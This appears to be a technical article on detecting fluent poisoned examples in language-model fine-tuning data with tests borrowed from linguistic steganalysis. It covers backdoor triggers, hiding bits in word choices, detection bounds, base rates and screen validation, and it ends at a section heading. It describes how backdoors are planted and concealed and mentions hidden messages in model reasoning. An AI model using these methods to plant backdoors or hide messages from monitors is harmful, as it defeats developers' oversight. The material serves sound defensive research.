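# Screening fine-tuning data for fluent poisoned examples with tests from linguistic steganalysis

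## Hidden messages in text and poisoned fine-tuning data

Linguistic steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, and linguistic steganalysis is the attempt to detect whether a text contains one. Analysts have mostly used statistical tests, which measure some property of a text, such as how often certain words appear, and compare it with what is expected of normal writing. Data poisoning is a newer but similar problem. An attacker plants examples in the data on which somebody else will train a language model, so that the model learns a behaviour its owner does not want. The attacker has good reason to make these examples read like the rest of the data, so an inspector must again look for hidden content in text that seems normal. Few researchers have tried steganalysis detectors on poisoned data, so any judgement of how well the methods transfer must rest partly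 on experiments with similar tests and partly on a close comparison of the two problems.

### Backdoors in fine-tuning data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller dataset assembled for a purpose, usually pairs of a prompt and the response the model should give. Each pair shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that similar responses become slightly more likely after similar prompts. Fine-tuning treats every pair alike, so the model also learns from any pairs that someone has slipped in and the owner would have rejected.

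A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered so that the trained model learns an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour can be general, but security researchers worry most about conditional cases. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor attack as one that implants a target behaviour which becomes active in the presence of a trigger. The trigger is the feature of an input that sets the behaviour off, and it can be a word, a phrase, or something much less tangible. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so its owner can test it at length and find nothing wrong.

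Companies buy fine-tuning data, download it from public repositories or collect it from contractors, and whoever hosts a popular dataset passes its contents on to everyone who downloads it. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* about the danger this supply chain poses for coding agents, which are models that write and run software on a user's machine. They warned that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's commands run on the victim's computer.

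Such an outcome may take very little poison. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch at three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each as a command-line agent. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the malicious command in roughly 92% of attempts when the trigger was present. The success rate rose with model size and stayed above zero even when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%. These figures do not apply directly to fine-tuning, because the same share of a smaller dataset amounts to far fewer examples. However, they do show that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data.

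A screen is one or more tests that the owner of a dataset applies before training on it. One reason to screen is that the later alternatives are weak. Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models and tested whether a defender with only the weights could recover the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered it. A simple look-up, which tries candidate strings in turn and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the true trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. A defender who still has the data is better placed, because the examples from which the model learned its rule must be in that data. The hard cases are fluent poison, which means poisoned examples whose text reads as normal, with no odd tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model processes)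 and no overtly harmful content.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons set out in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, who will put both of them in solitary confinement if he sees anything in cipher. They must therefore hide the plan in letters that seem innocuous. Steganography hides the plan's existence, whereas encryption would hide only its contents. Simmons had a real case in mind, which Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each side needed to be sure that a device that reported the number of missiles could not also secretly reveal their location.

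A letter with nothing hidden in it is a cover text. A letter that carries a hidden message is a stegotext, and the hidden message is its payload. Anderson adopts the convention from cryptography that the warden knows the general method and the prisoners' safety rests only on a secret key. He also distinguishes passive wardens, who stop a letter or let it through, from active ones, who alter it on the way. Wartime postal censors were active wardens. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask which it was. A person screening training data is normally a passive warden, who keeps or drops each example. An active warden would paraphrase the whole dataset, which would reduce the quality of the data somewhat.

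### How word choices carry bits

Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, divide the methods of hiding into two families. The older family works by modification: the sender starts from a finished cover text and changes it. The changes may be single words, as when a writer picks one of two synonyms to signify a 0 and the other to signify a 1, or they may go deeper, into the order of clauses or the switch from active to passive. (Tricks with spacing, fonts and invisible characters also exist, but they leave the language untouched, and simple clean-up of the text tends to destroy them.)

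Anderson sketches a scheme in which Alice uses her key to compute one bit from each sentence of a letter. Her software beeps when the bit is wrong, about every other sentence, and she rewrites the sentence until the bit is right. If she relies on a standard substitution, such as "is able" for "can", she must avoid shifting the frequencies of those expressions so far that the warden could measure the change. Steganalysis can use such shifts to detect hidden messages. Modification also carries little hidden data, because a text has only so many places where a change does no harm.

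The newer family works by generation. There is no original letter; a language model writes one from scratch, and the secret bits decide which of several plausible words comes next. An example from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding*, shows the mechanism. After the word "I", their model proposes eight candidates for the next word. The sender gives each candidate a binary code by Huffman's method, in which likelier items get shorter codes and no code forms the beginning of another. With invented probabilities that keep the arithmetic simple, the codes could be these:

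| Next word after "I" | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| have | 1/4 | 00 |
| am | 1/4 | 01 |
| will | 1/8 | 100 |
| was | 1/8 | 101 |
| would | 1/16 | 1100 |
| bought | 1/16 | 1101 |
| got | 1/16 | 1110 |
| can | 1/16 | 1111 |

Suppose the secret message begins 1010100. The first three bits are the code for "was", so the letter begins "I was". The model then produces a new table of candidates to follow "I was", with new codes, and the next bits determine which one is used. Bob runs the same model to build the same table, looks up "was" and writes down 101.

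How easy the hidden message is to detect depends on the codes. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so a given three-bit code comes up one time in eight. The model gave "was" exactly that probability in the table, and hiding the message leaves the word frequencies unchanged. Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of one half, so Huffman coding distorts them slightly, and cruder codes distort them badly. If each of the eight words had a three-bit code, "bought" would follow "I" twice as often as it should and "have" half as often. Yang and colleagues wrote that earlier systems with such fixed-length codes produced poor text that was easy to detect.

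Their own system counted short word sequences and is now mainly of historical interest. Large language models now generate the text, and Yan and colleagues list several methods that leave the model's word probabilities exactly unchanged at every step. Comparing text from these methods with the model's ordinary output reveals nothing. The survey also notes that this guarantee is limited, because text that matches a language model perfectly can still differ from what people write.

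Yan and colleagues define the embedding rate as the payload bits divided by the total bits in the stegotext, expressed as a percentage. Researchers also report bits per token. The codes in the table carry 2.75 bits per word on average, so a sentence of twenty such words would hold 55 bits. If a word and its space take six characters of eight bits each, the sentence occupies 960 bits, and the embedding rate is 55/960, or about 5.7%. One bit per sentence, as in Alice's beeping letter, gives a rate of about 0.1%. A lower rate generally disturbs fewer choices and leaves the warden less to measure.

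### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The receiver of a stegotext needs a key to read the hidden message. A poisoned dataset delivers its payload without a key, when an ordinary training run, set up by people who know nothing of the attacker's plan, fits the model to a regularity that links trigger and response. In principle this favours the defender. Without the key, good stegotext can be statistically indistinguishable from cover text, in a sense made precise by formal definitions of security, whereas any learner of similar ability to the model can detect a regularity that training can pick up.

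A fine-tuning set is full of regularities, nearly all of them legitimate, and nothing marks the bad one. The exact trigger may also be missing from the data. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on prompts that referred to a politician by various titles. The plain name that later triggered the behaviour never appeared in the training data, so a search for it would have found nothing.

The payloads also differ in size. Steganographers judge a method partly by how many bits it fits into a paragraph, while a backdoor may need only a single rule, with each poisoned example supplying another instance of it. Embedding rate therefore has no exact counterpart in poisoning. The nearest is the share of examples that are poisoned, which Hughes and colleagues set at 1, 5 or 10%, with most of their models at 10%. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, cites an experiment in which poisoning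 3% of the training data gave a 100% success rate on Llama-7B, a model from 2023. A defender should not treat 3% as a floor, because Zhang found much smaller shares sufficient in pretraining. How noticeable each poisoned example is also matters. A dataset can contain a few examples with a glaring oddity or many with a faint one, and a test that suits the first case may be useless for the second.

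The defender gains most from repetition. Alice can send her plan once, and two of her letters may share nothing except the slight distortion her method leaves. A backdoor normally has to recur, because the model must see the link between trigger and behaviour often enough to learn it. Hughes and colleagues, for example, put a triggering phrase or concept into every poisoned example. Anderson argued that the more text a warden sees, the better he can estimate its statistics, and the less the prisoners can safely hide in each letter, perhaps down to a rate that tends to zero. By the same reasoning, a pooled test, which combines weak evidence from many examples into one verdict on the whole set, could detect poison that no single example reveals. This is an inference from steganography, and it assumes that the poisoned examples differ from clean text in the same direction.

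The last difference weakens the analogy most. A stegotext carries its payload in the text itself, so a steganalysis tool classifies one text at a time. In a fine-tuning set, the payload often lies in the pairing of prompt and response. Hughes and colleagues include a backdoor of this sort, in which the prompts mention a certain famous person and the responses disparage that person. The prompts are ordinary questions, and the responses are also unremarkable, since many people write unfavourable things about the famous. Only the consistency with which the disparagement follows the mention is abnormal, and a tool that scores prompts and responses separately cannot detect it.

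### Five kinds of trace

Researchers classify backdoors in several ways, and their labels conflict. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a trigger "syntactic" if it depends on surface wording of any kind and "semantic" if it depends on meaning. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers based on grammatical structure. *Lethe* classes attacks that use either topics or sentence patterns as "triggerless". Sorting poisoned text by the trace it leaves in the data is more useful for choosing a test. There are five kinds of trace, and one example can show more than one.

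1. A rare inserted token. *GradSentry* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned samples, traces this kind back to early attacks that dropped meaningless letter pairs into otherwise normal sentences. The text is visibly odd, so it hardly counts as fluent. Rarity is relative, though. One trigger used by Hughes and colleagues is a common chat abbreviation for "please", which would stand out in a set of legal questions and disappear in a set of text messages. Everything depends on the reference text, the sample of presumed clean text with which a test compares the data.

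2. A fixed phrase. The poisoned examples share a whole phrase or sentence, which can be perfectly good English. In one case from Hughes and colleagues it is a short statement of the year: the clean prompts give one year and the poisoned prompts the next. No reader would pause at either. The trace is that the same wording comes back too often, and in the company of the wrong responses.

3. An unusual style or syntax. Here the wording varies from example to example while the manner stays the same. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes style triggers, which recast a sentence in another style while preserving its meaning, and syntax triggers, which impose a particular sentence structure. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, even the way one specific model paraphrases can serve as a trigger. This is the closest relative of steganography by rewriting, since in both cases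 someone has rephrased a normal sentence and left the content alone. Tests that pick up rewritten stegotext are therefore natural candidates for it, though the likeness is no proof that they work.

4. An ordinary topic or name used as the trigger. Some attacks, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes, do without an explicit trigger and use a concept that already occurs in natural data. The prompts about the famous person belong here. Nobody has disturbed the wording of the prompt, so an analyst who studies the prompts alone has little to find, and an active warden who paraphrased them would leave the topic in place. Steganography has no real equivalent. The trace is an association between a subject and a kind of response.

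5. A signal spread over many normal sentences. No word, phrase or single example stands out, and the trace is a slight lean across a large number of them. *GradSentry* comes near this when it describes style triggers as distributed across entire sentences, and also when it describes composite attacks, which place different triggers in several parts of an input at once. The kinship is with generated stegotext, in which every word is plausible where it stands and only the long-run frequencies are off. The evidence for this fifth kind is the thinnest, and the idea that tests for generated stegotext would suit it is so far an inference.

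## Setting up the test: reference text, thresholds and rare poison

A defender can measure each of these traces, but a screen must also decide whether to keep or drop each example. Statisticians treat such decisions as hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the example comes from the same source as the clean data, and the alternative is that someone has poisoned it. The test scores each example, for instance by how surprising its wording is, and flags those whose score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a clean example that the test flags. A miss is a poisoned example that it doesn't flag, so the miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate. With the same scoring method, a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Reducing both requires a score that better separates clean examples from poisoned ones.

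The same set-up applies to a whole dataset, where the null hypothesis is that nobody has poisoned any of it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalised this version in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, clean examples come independently from one distribution, and an attacker replaces a share of them with examples from another. They rank defenders by what they know. The least informed has only the trained model and some clean samples. Someone who screens data against a reference text is slightly better informed, because they have the training set as well as the clean samples. The next defender knows the exact distribution of clean data, and an ideal defender also knows the distribution of the poison. Extra knowledge never makes a defender worse, so if a defender who knows the exact clean distribution fails at a task,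 anyone with only a reference text must fail too.

### Cachin's bound and Hopper's game

Steganographers have the opposite interest, and want to know how well a hiding method would stand up to any test at all. According to Yan and colleagues, Christian Cachin was the first to give an information-theoretic answer, in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and S(x) the probability that a steganographer does. Cachin measured the gap between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy:

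D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. The logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that the text x gives for the sender being innocent, and D is its average over innocent letters. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The system is then perfectly secure, and the warden can do no better than guess.

The divergence limits both kinds of error at once. A warden's test reduces each letter to a yes or a no, and no such processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they were before. The divergence between the verdicts is therefore at most D. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, this gives

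α · log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) · log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(C‖S)

If D is 0.1 bits per letter, a warden who accepts 5% false alarms can catch at most about 17% of stegotexts, and one who accepts no false alarms can catch at most 7%. With n independent letters, the limit on the right-hand side rises to n times D, which is consistent with Anderson's point about wardens who see more text.

Cachin's bound holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power, which is more protection than most steganographers need. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford required security only against wardens with limited computing time. They also pointed out that Cachin's construction assumes that every ordering of the cover texts is equally likely, which isn't true of real correspondence. They modeled normal communication as a "channel", a probability distribution over sequences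 of documents, so the next letter can depend on the ones before it.

They define security by a game. The warden faces a black box that either hides messages or merely draws innocent documents of the same length from the channel. He knows the channel, the hiding method and the earlier correspondence, and he even chooses the messages. He does not know the key, or which kind of box he has. After a limited number of queries he guesses, and his advantage is

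advantage = | Pr(he answers "stegotext" when the box hides messages) − Pr(he answers "stegotext" when it does not) |

A warden's advantage is the absolute difference between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The system is secure if no warden within set limits on running time and queries has an advantage above some small ε. A warden without those limits might still win by trying every possible key.

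Both definitions compare stegotext with a particular idea of normal text. Hopper and colleagues stress that their proofs require a sender who can draw perfect samples from the channel, which a human probably cannot do. Language models come much closer, because software can compute the probability of each possible next word and sample from those probabilities any number of times. This is how schemes that leave a model's word probabilities unchanged reach a divergence of exactly zero.

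The zero is relative to the model's own output. Let H be the distribution of human text and M that of the model. If S equals M, then D(H‖S) equals D(H‖M), so a warden who compares letters with human writing can detect the stegotext exactly as well as the model's innocent output. He can recognise that a machine wrote the letter, but not whether it carries a message. The trained classifiers in later sections cannot overcome this limit.

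Steganalysis benchmarks tend to mix the detection of hidden messages with the detection of machine writing. In the usual protocol, as Yan and colleagues describe it, researchers take sentences from film reviews, tweets or news articles as cover texts, then give the openings of those sentences to a steganographic model, which writes the stegotexts. Because only the cover texts are written by people, a detector can score well partly by recognising machine writing. That would help little on a dataset in which a machine wrote nearly everything.

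### Why effective poison must change the data

Unlike a steganographer, a poisoner cannot hope for zero divergence, because a training run has no key and can be affected only by a difference in the data. A short proof shows that this limits how well effective poison can be hidden.

Fix a trigger and a target behaviour in advance. Let P(D) be the probability that the clean source yields the dataset D, and Q(D) the probability that it does so with the attacker at work. For each dataset, let s(D) be the chance that a model trained on it shows the target behaviour when the trigger appears, averaged over the randomness of training. The attacker's expected gain is the success rate with poison minus the success rate without it:

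gain = Σ Q(D) · s(D) − Σ P(D) · s(D) = Σ [Q(D) − P(D)] · s(D)

Since s(D) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if s(D) is 1 for every dataset that the attacker makes more likely and 0 for all the others. Hence

gain ≤ Σ [Q(D) − P(D)], summed over the datasets with Q(D) > P(D)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P, Q), which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Flagging a dataset is an event, so TV(P, Q) is the highest hit rate minus false-alarm rate that any test of the whole dataset could achieve. In Hopper's game, it is the advantage of a warden with unlimited computation.

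Suppose that models trained on clean data show the target behaviour 2% of the time and models trained on poisoned data show it 92% of the time. The gain is 0.90, so there must be a test that flags poisoned datasets at a rate at least 90 percentage points above its rate for clean ones. One such test is to train a model on the dataset and try the trigger, but this requires knowing the trigger.

The difference can also be very small in any single example. Pichler and colleagues show that, for independent examples, the distance between the dataset distributions is at most the expected number of poisoned examples times the distance between the distributions of a single poisoned example and a single clean one. With 50 poisoned examples and a gain of 0.90, the distance per example must be at least 0.90/50, or 0.018. This guarantees only that some test of a single example has a hit rate at least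 1.8 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, which is nearly useless by itself. Actual poison may be much easier to spot.

The total variation distance describes the best test for one particular pair P and Q, but a defender does not know the poison and so does not know Q. Pichler and colleagues prove that this can make detection impossible. They consider a defender who knows the exact distribution of clean examples and must detect every kind of poison whose distribution is at least a given distance from the clean one, even if that distance is large. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and poison against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, the dataset must be at least about as large as the square root of that number. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470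 possible forms. By their formula, a defender who wanted to be right three times out of four against all poison at a distance of at least one half would need more than 10^234 examples.

To see why, suppose that clean examples are drawn evenly from an enormous library of sentences, and poison is drawn evenly from an arbitrary half of the same library. The clean source could have supplied any of the poisoned sentences, so a defender who does not know which half the attacker used cannot tell the two sources apart until some sentences start to repeat. The theorem describes the worst case, because real text has far more structure than this and real poison repeats itself. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have succeeded in specific settings. They rule out a test that works without any prior knowledge of what the poison looks like.

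Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They argue that successful trigger poison always leaves a statistically detectable dependence, and they offer a polynomial-time test that does better than guessing even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their defender starts from a data source that was clean at some point, and their proof assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information. On two collections of images, the test's error rates came within 1.2 percentage points of those of the best existing method. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because "better than guessing" sets no minimum margin and the worst case in Pichler and colleagues includes poison that might have no effect on a model at all. For fluent text, the guarantee in Esfandiari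 and colleagues is a reason to keep looking, but it does not establish how large the detectable difference would be.

### A trigger is also a feature

The total variation argument needs a trigger that the attacker fixed in advance. An attacker who can choose the trigger afterwards may not have to change the data, because models can learn features from unaltered data that behave like backdoors. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on the unaltered collection associate tennis balls with the "tennis ball" label so strongly that adding a ball to an unrelated picture can change the answer. The paper also cites a finding that antlers push another image classifier towards "deer".

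They then did the reverse and planted a trigger that looks natural. They added hats, which ordinary photographs sometimes contain, to correctly labelled pictures of cats. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that we can't decide whether a detector should flag those pictures without making assumptions about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and datasets are full of such features.

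The difficulty is, if anything, worse for text. Suppose that in a cooking assistant's fine-tuning set, every prompt that mentions nuts receives a response with an allergy warning. This conditional rule has the same form as one installed by a backdoor, but the dataset's owner wants it. The owner would not want a similar rule that recommended one brand of oil whenever the prompt mentioned frying. The statistics don't show which rules the owner wants. A screen can find an unusually strong association, but somebody who knows what the dataset is for has to judge it.

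Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in a model's internal representations. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Still others assume that the clean data contains enough well-supported features to outweigh any small group of examples. Each defence fails when its assumption is false. The same is true of the steganalysis tests. A word-frequency test assumes that the poison changes how often some words appear, and a perplexity test assumes that the poison's perplexity differs from that of the surrounding text.

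Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much a model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. To measure it, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers, each on a random part of the data. When they checked the assumption using the known poison, the estimated strength ranked a randomly chosen poisoned example above a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time in seven of eight experiments. In the eighth, the figure was 61%, because the dataset held so much poison that half of the poison already had the full effect and one more example changed nothing. The figure rose to 99% when they trained on smaller subsets. Their detector, which had to find the poisoned group without knowing which examples were poisoned, ranked such pairs correctly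 between 74% and 96% of the time.

This evidence comes from images, and the method would be too expensive to repeat 100,000 times on a large language model. Still, it suggests that it is sensible to assume a trigger affects the model, since it would not be worth planting otherwise, rather than to assume it is rare, odd or ungrammatical.

### Choosing the reference text

In practice, a defender has no formula for the distribution of clean text and uses a reference text instead. If the reference text has distribution R and the clean examples in the dataset have distribution P, a test's false-alarm rate can differ between the two by up to TV(R, P). A threshold that flags 5% of the reference text may flag a much larger or smaller share of the clean examples.

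As an invented example, suppose that clean scores follow a bell curve and the defender sets the threshold so that 5% of the reference text exceeds it. If the clean part of the dataset scores half a standard deviation higher than the reference, perhaps because it is a little more technical, the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%. If it scores a full standard deviation higher, the rate rises to 26%. A mismatch in the other direction is harder to notice and more dangerous. If clean and poisoned examples both score half a standard deviation lower than expected, false alarms drop below 2%, which looks like an improvement, but the hit rate falls from an expected 90% to 78%.

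A mismatch with the reference text affects pooled tests more than tests of single examples, because adding data reduces random variation but not the mismatch. Over 10,000 examples, the random variation in the average score is only a hundredth of a standard deviation. A mismatch of a twentieth of a standard deviation would be invisible in any one example, but it is five times the random variation in the average, so a pooled test would flag a clean dataset as poisoned. Fifty poisoned examples, each scoring three standard deviations too high, would move the same average by only 0.015 standard deviations.

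The best reference is probably an earlier copy of the same dataset, from before the attacker could have reached it, but few defenders have one. A random sample of the dataset, read by hand, at least matches in topic and style, though the reader may well miss fluent poison. The effect of missed poison depends on the threshold. If 0.5% of the sample is poisoned, a threshold that flags the top 5% will hardly move, but one that flags only the top 0.05% will rise a great deal, because the poison may fill the top of the list and push the cut-off above most of the examples it should catch. Public text on the same subject avoids this contamination but matches the dataset less closely.

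Developers now often train one model on another's responses, so much fine-tuning data contains little human prose. Nearly all of it looks abnormal compared with a human reference, whether it is clean or poisoned. A reference drawn from some other model may be no better. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, for the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Classical detection needs a known benign reference, and they note that normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that a reference drawn from one may not fit another. They add that building the reference is circular, since one must first know which texts are benign. Fine-tuning responses differ from reasoning traces, but it is reasonable to infer that both objections apply to them too.

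A defender who knows which model wrote the responses can give it the same prompts again and use the new answers as the reference. Their style will closely match the original responses as long as the settings and instructions are also the same. But if the model was itself compromised, the new answers may contain the same poison, and the comparison would miss it. If a dataset mixes several sources, giving each one its own reference and threshold is safer. Otherwise the screen may mostly flag examples from whichever source is least like the rest.

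### Rare poison and false alarms

Even a well-matched screen gives disappointing results when poison is rare. Take a dataset of 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and a test with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches 45 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 clean examples, or about 498. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, is 45 out of 543, or about 8%. The same test looks excellent on a set that is half poison:

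| Dataset | Poisoned | Clean | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| Rare poison | 50 | 9,950 | 45 | about 498 | 8% |

The test has not changed between the two rows. In general, if π is the share of poison, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

precision = π·h / [π·h + (1 − π)·f]

and when π is small, nearly everything depends on f. To reach a precision of 50% in this dataset, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.45%. For 90% it would have to fall to 0.05%, or about five clean examples in the whole set.

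Most published steganalysis figures come from balanced sets, in which the two classes are roughly equal in size. Yan and colleagues note that the four usual measures suit such sets. These measures are accuracy, precision, recall (the hit rate) and F1 (which combines precision and recall). Accuracy is especially misleading when poison is rare. The test above classifies 95% of the 10,000 examples correctly, but a test that flagged nothing would classify 99.5% correctly and catch no poison. The hit rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, so those are the two numbers to take from a steganalysis paper. Backdoor research has a related weakness. Pichler and colleagues found that, for almost all defences, researchers report results only for backdoored models and give no false-positive rate for clean ones, although clean models are probably more common.

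Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged examples. A human reviewer would read about twelve for each poisoned one, and the poisoned one may look as innocent as the rest. Adding a second test can raise the precision. If it had the same two rates as the first and its errors were independent, the examples flagged by both tests would include about 40 poisoned and 25 clean ones, a precision of 62%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both tests are likely to flag an unusual but harmless example. Requiring two flags also misses some poisoned examples that one test would have caught.

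A defender who deletes everything flagged loses 498 good examples, which may be acceptable. The more serious concern is the five poisoned examples that remain, about 0.05% of the reduced set. Deletion has cut the poison to a tenth of its original amount, but the defender can't tell from the precision whether that is still enough to install the behaviour.

### Validating a screen

A defender can measure how well a screen performs by testing it on examples already known to be clean or poisoned. The defender first sets the threshold on clean reference text, then checks the false-alarm rate on separate clean examples. Even if the screen flags none of 1,000 clean examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. To support a rate of 0.05%, the defender would need about 6,000 clean examples with no flags. The threshold should then stay fixed, because if the defender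 adjusts it after seeing which poisoned examples it misses, the test measures only how well a threshold can fit those examples.

The next step is to plant known poison with a harmless target behaviour in a copy of the dataset and count how much of it the screen catches. Each of the five kinds of trace needs its own count, because a screen that catches every rare token and no topic trigger would still average 50% on an equal mix of the two. The planted share should be realistic, because a pooled test that works when 10% of the data is poisoned may find nothing at 0.5%.

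A test with few planted examples gives only a rough estimate of the screen's hit rate. If the screen catches none of 50, its true hit rate could still be up to about 6%, because a screen with hit rate h misses all 50 with probability (1 − h)^50, which stays above 5% until h reaches about 5.8%. A rate that low would be useless for finding individual examples, though perhaps not for a pooled test. If the screen catches 45 of 50, the result is compatible with true rates from about 78% to 97%. These calculations treat the 50 examples as independent. If the examples all follow one pattern, the screen may catch or miss them together, and testing 50 near-copies may give the defender little more information than testing a handful.

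The effect of the screen's deletions should be compared with that of deleting the same number of examples at random, since any deletion removes some poison. In the dataset above, the screen deletes 543 examples, 45 of them poisoned, while 543 random deletions would remove about three poisoned examples. The comparison is better if the random deletions match the flagged examples in length and source. Otherwise, a screen that mainly flags long examples may get credit for an effect that removing any long examples would have had.

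Finally, the defender trains a model on each version of the dataset and measures how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour and how well the model does its ordinary work. One version should contain no planted poison, to show how often the behaviour occurs by chance, and another should contain all of it. The defender should preferably train on each version several times, since results vary between runs.

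The image experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate why retraining is worthwhile. In one, 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, and the trigger reduced the model's accuracy from 87% to 20%. They deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained the model. Accuracy with the trigger present rose to 85%, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than two points. Because only 1.5% of all the images were poisoned, at most 15% of the deleted ones were, so the screen removed the backdoor despite its poor precision. Another detector, which looks for clusters in the model's internal representations, left accuracy with the trigger at 20%. Khaddaj and colleagues compared their method with four other detectors but not with random removal, so their results don't show how much of the recovery would have come from deleting a random 10% of the images. With this much poison, it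 would probably have been very little.

In another experiment from the same series, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 87% to 76% before any data was removed. With an attack that weak, it is hard to show that screening helps. The defender should therefore first confirm that the planted poison works on a model trained on the unscreened data. Otherwise, a model that ignores the trigger after screening might have ignored it without screening too.

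## Testing word frequencies and word–label links

The oldest tests in steganalysis count words. They make a sensible first screen because they run quickly, need no trained language model and give the defender a list of suspicious words to check. Steganographers learned early to evade these tests, and their methods give some idea of which poisoned examples a word count will miss.

### Counting words and synonyms

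Analysts first compared word counts with those of a reference text to detect the output of programs such as Nicetext and Texto, which generated sentences from word lists and simple rules. The output looked like English but was meaningless, and its word frequencies reflected the program's lists more than normal usage. *A statistical algorithm for linguistic steganography detection based on distribution of words* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2008) presents a detector based on how words are distributed within a passage. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (Nechta and Fionov, 2011) describes another detector from 2008, which fed each text's word frequencies and their variance to a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. On texts longer than 5 kilobytes (about 850 words), its false-alarm and miss rates totaled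 less than 7.05%.

Translation-based steganography, a later target of steganalysis, is closer to fluent poison. The sender translates a text and hides bits in the choice between acceptable translations of each sentence. No sentence looks odd, but Nechta and Fionov report that the stegotext contains fewer high-frequency words than natural or normally translated text. A detector that used this difference reached 87.7% accuracy on texts of 20 kilobytes. Another, which also measured the distances between words, reached 97.65% at 10 kilobytes and 99.69% at 20. Both needed several pages of text to classify it, whereas a fine-tuning response may be two sentences long.

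Synonym tests cover a narrower set of words. T-Lex, the first practical program for hiding bits by swapping synonyms, sometimes produced clumsy English, as when it changed "soon afterwards dispatched" to "soon subsequently dispatched". It was also statistically weak because it treated synonyms as interchangeable. Writers strongly prefer some synonyms to others, but T-Lex chose between them according to random message bits, so it used each about equally often.

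Suppose that writers choose the commoner of two synonyms 80% of the time, and that a share r of the places where either could stand carries a message bit. The commoner word's share in the stegotext is then

0.8 · (1 − r) + 0.5 · r

If every place carries a bit, the share falls to 50%, which is easy to notice. If a quarter of them do, it falls only to 72.5%. Over 100 such places, the share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a drop of 7.5 points is suggestive at best. Over 400 places, the same drop is almost four standard deviations. A detector can combine evidence from many sets of synonyms, but it still needs a long text or one in which many of the places carry bits.

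Steganographers responded to these tests with schemes that disturb word frequencies less. *A Word-Embedding-Based Steganalysis Method for Linguistic Steganography via Synonym Substitution* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reviews several of them. One swaps words in both directions, towards rarer and towards more common words, so that the totals hardly change. Another, matrix coding, makes fewer swaps. It can store three bits in a group of seven synonyms by changing at most one of them. For random messages, this changes one synonym in eight, compared with one in two for the simple method that uses pairs of synonyms. A third scheme estimates the statistical and linguistic damage of each possible swap and tries to minimize the total.

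Poison does not need to carry many bits, so it may leave most word frequencies unchanged even without special coding. This is an inference from the steganography results, but the trials on fluent poison described below are consistent with it.

### Scoring words by their neighbours

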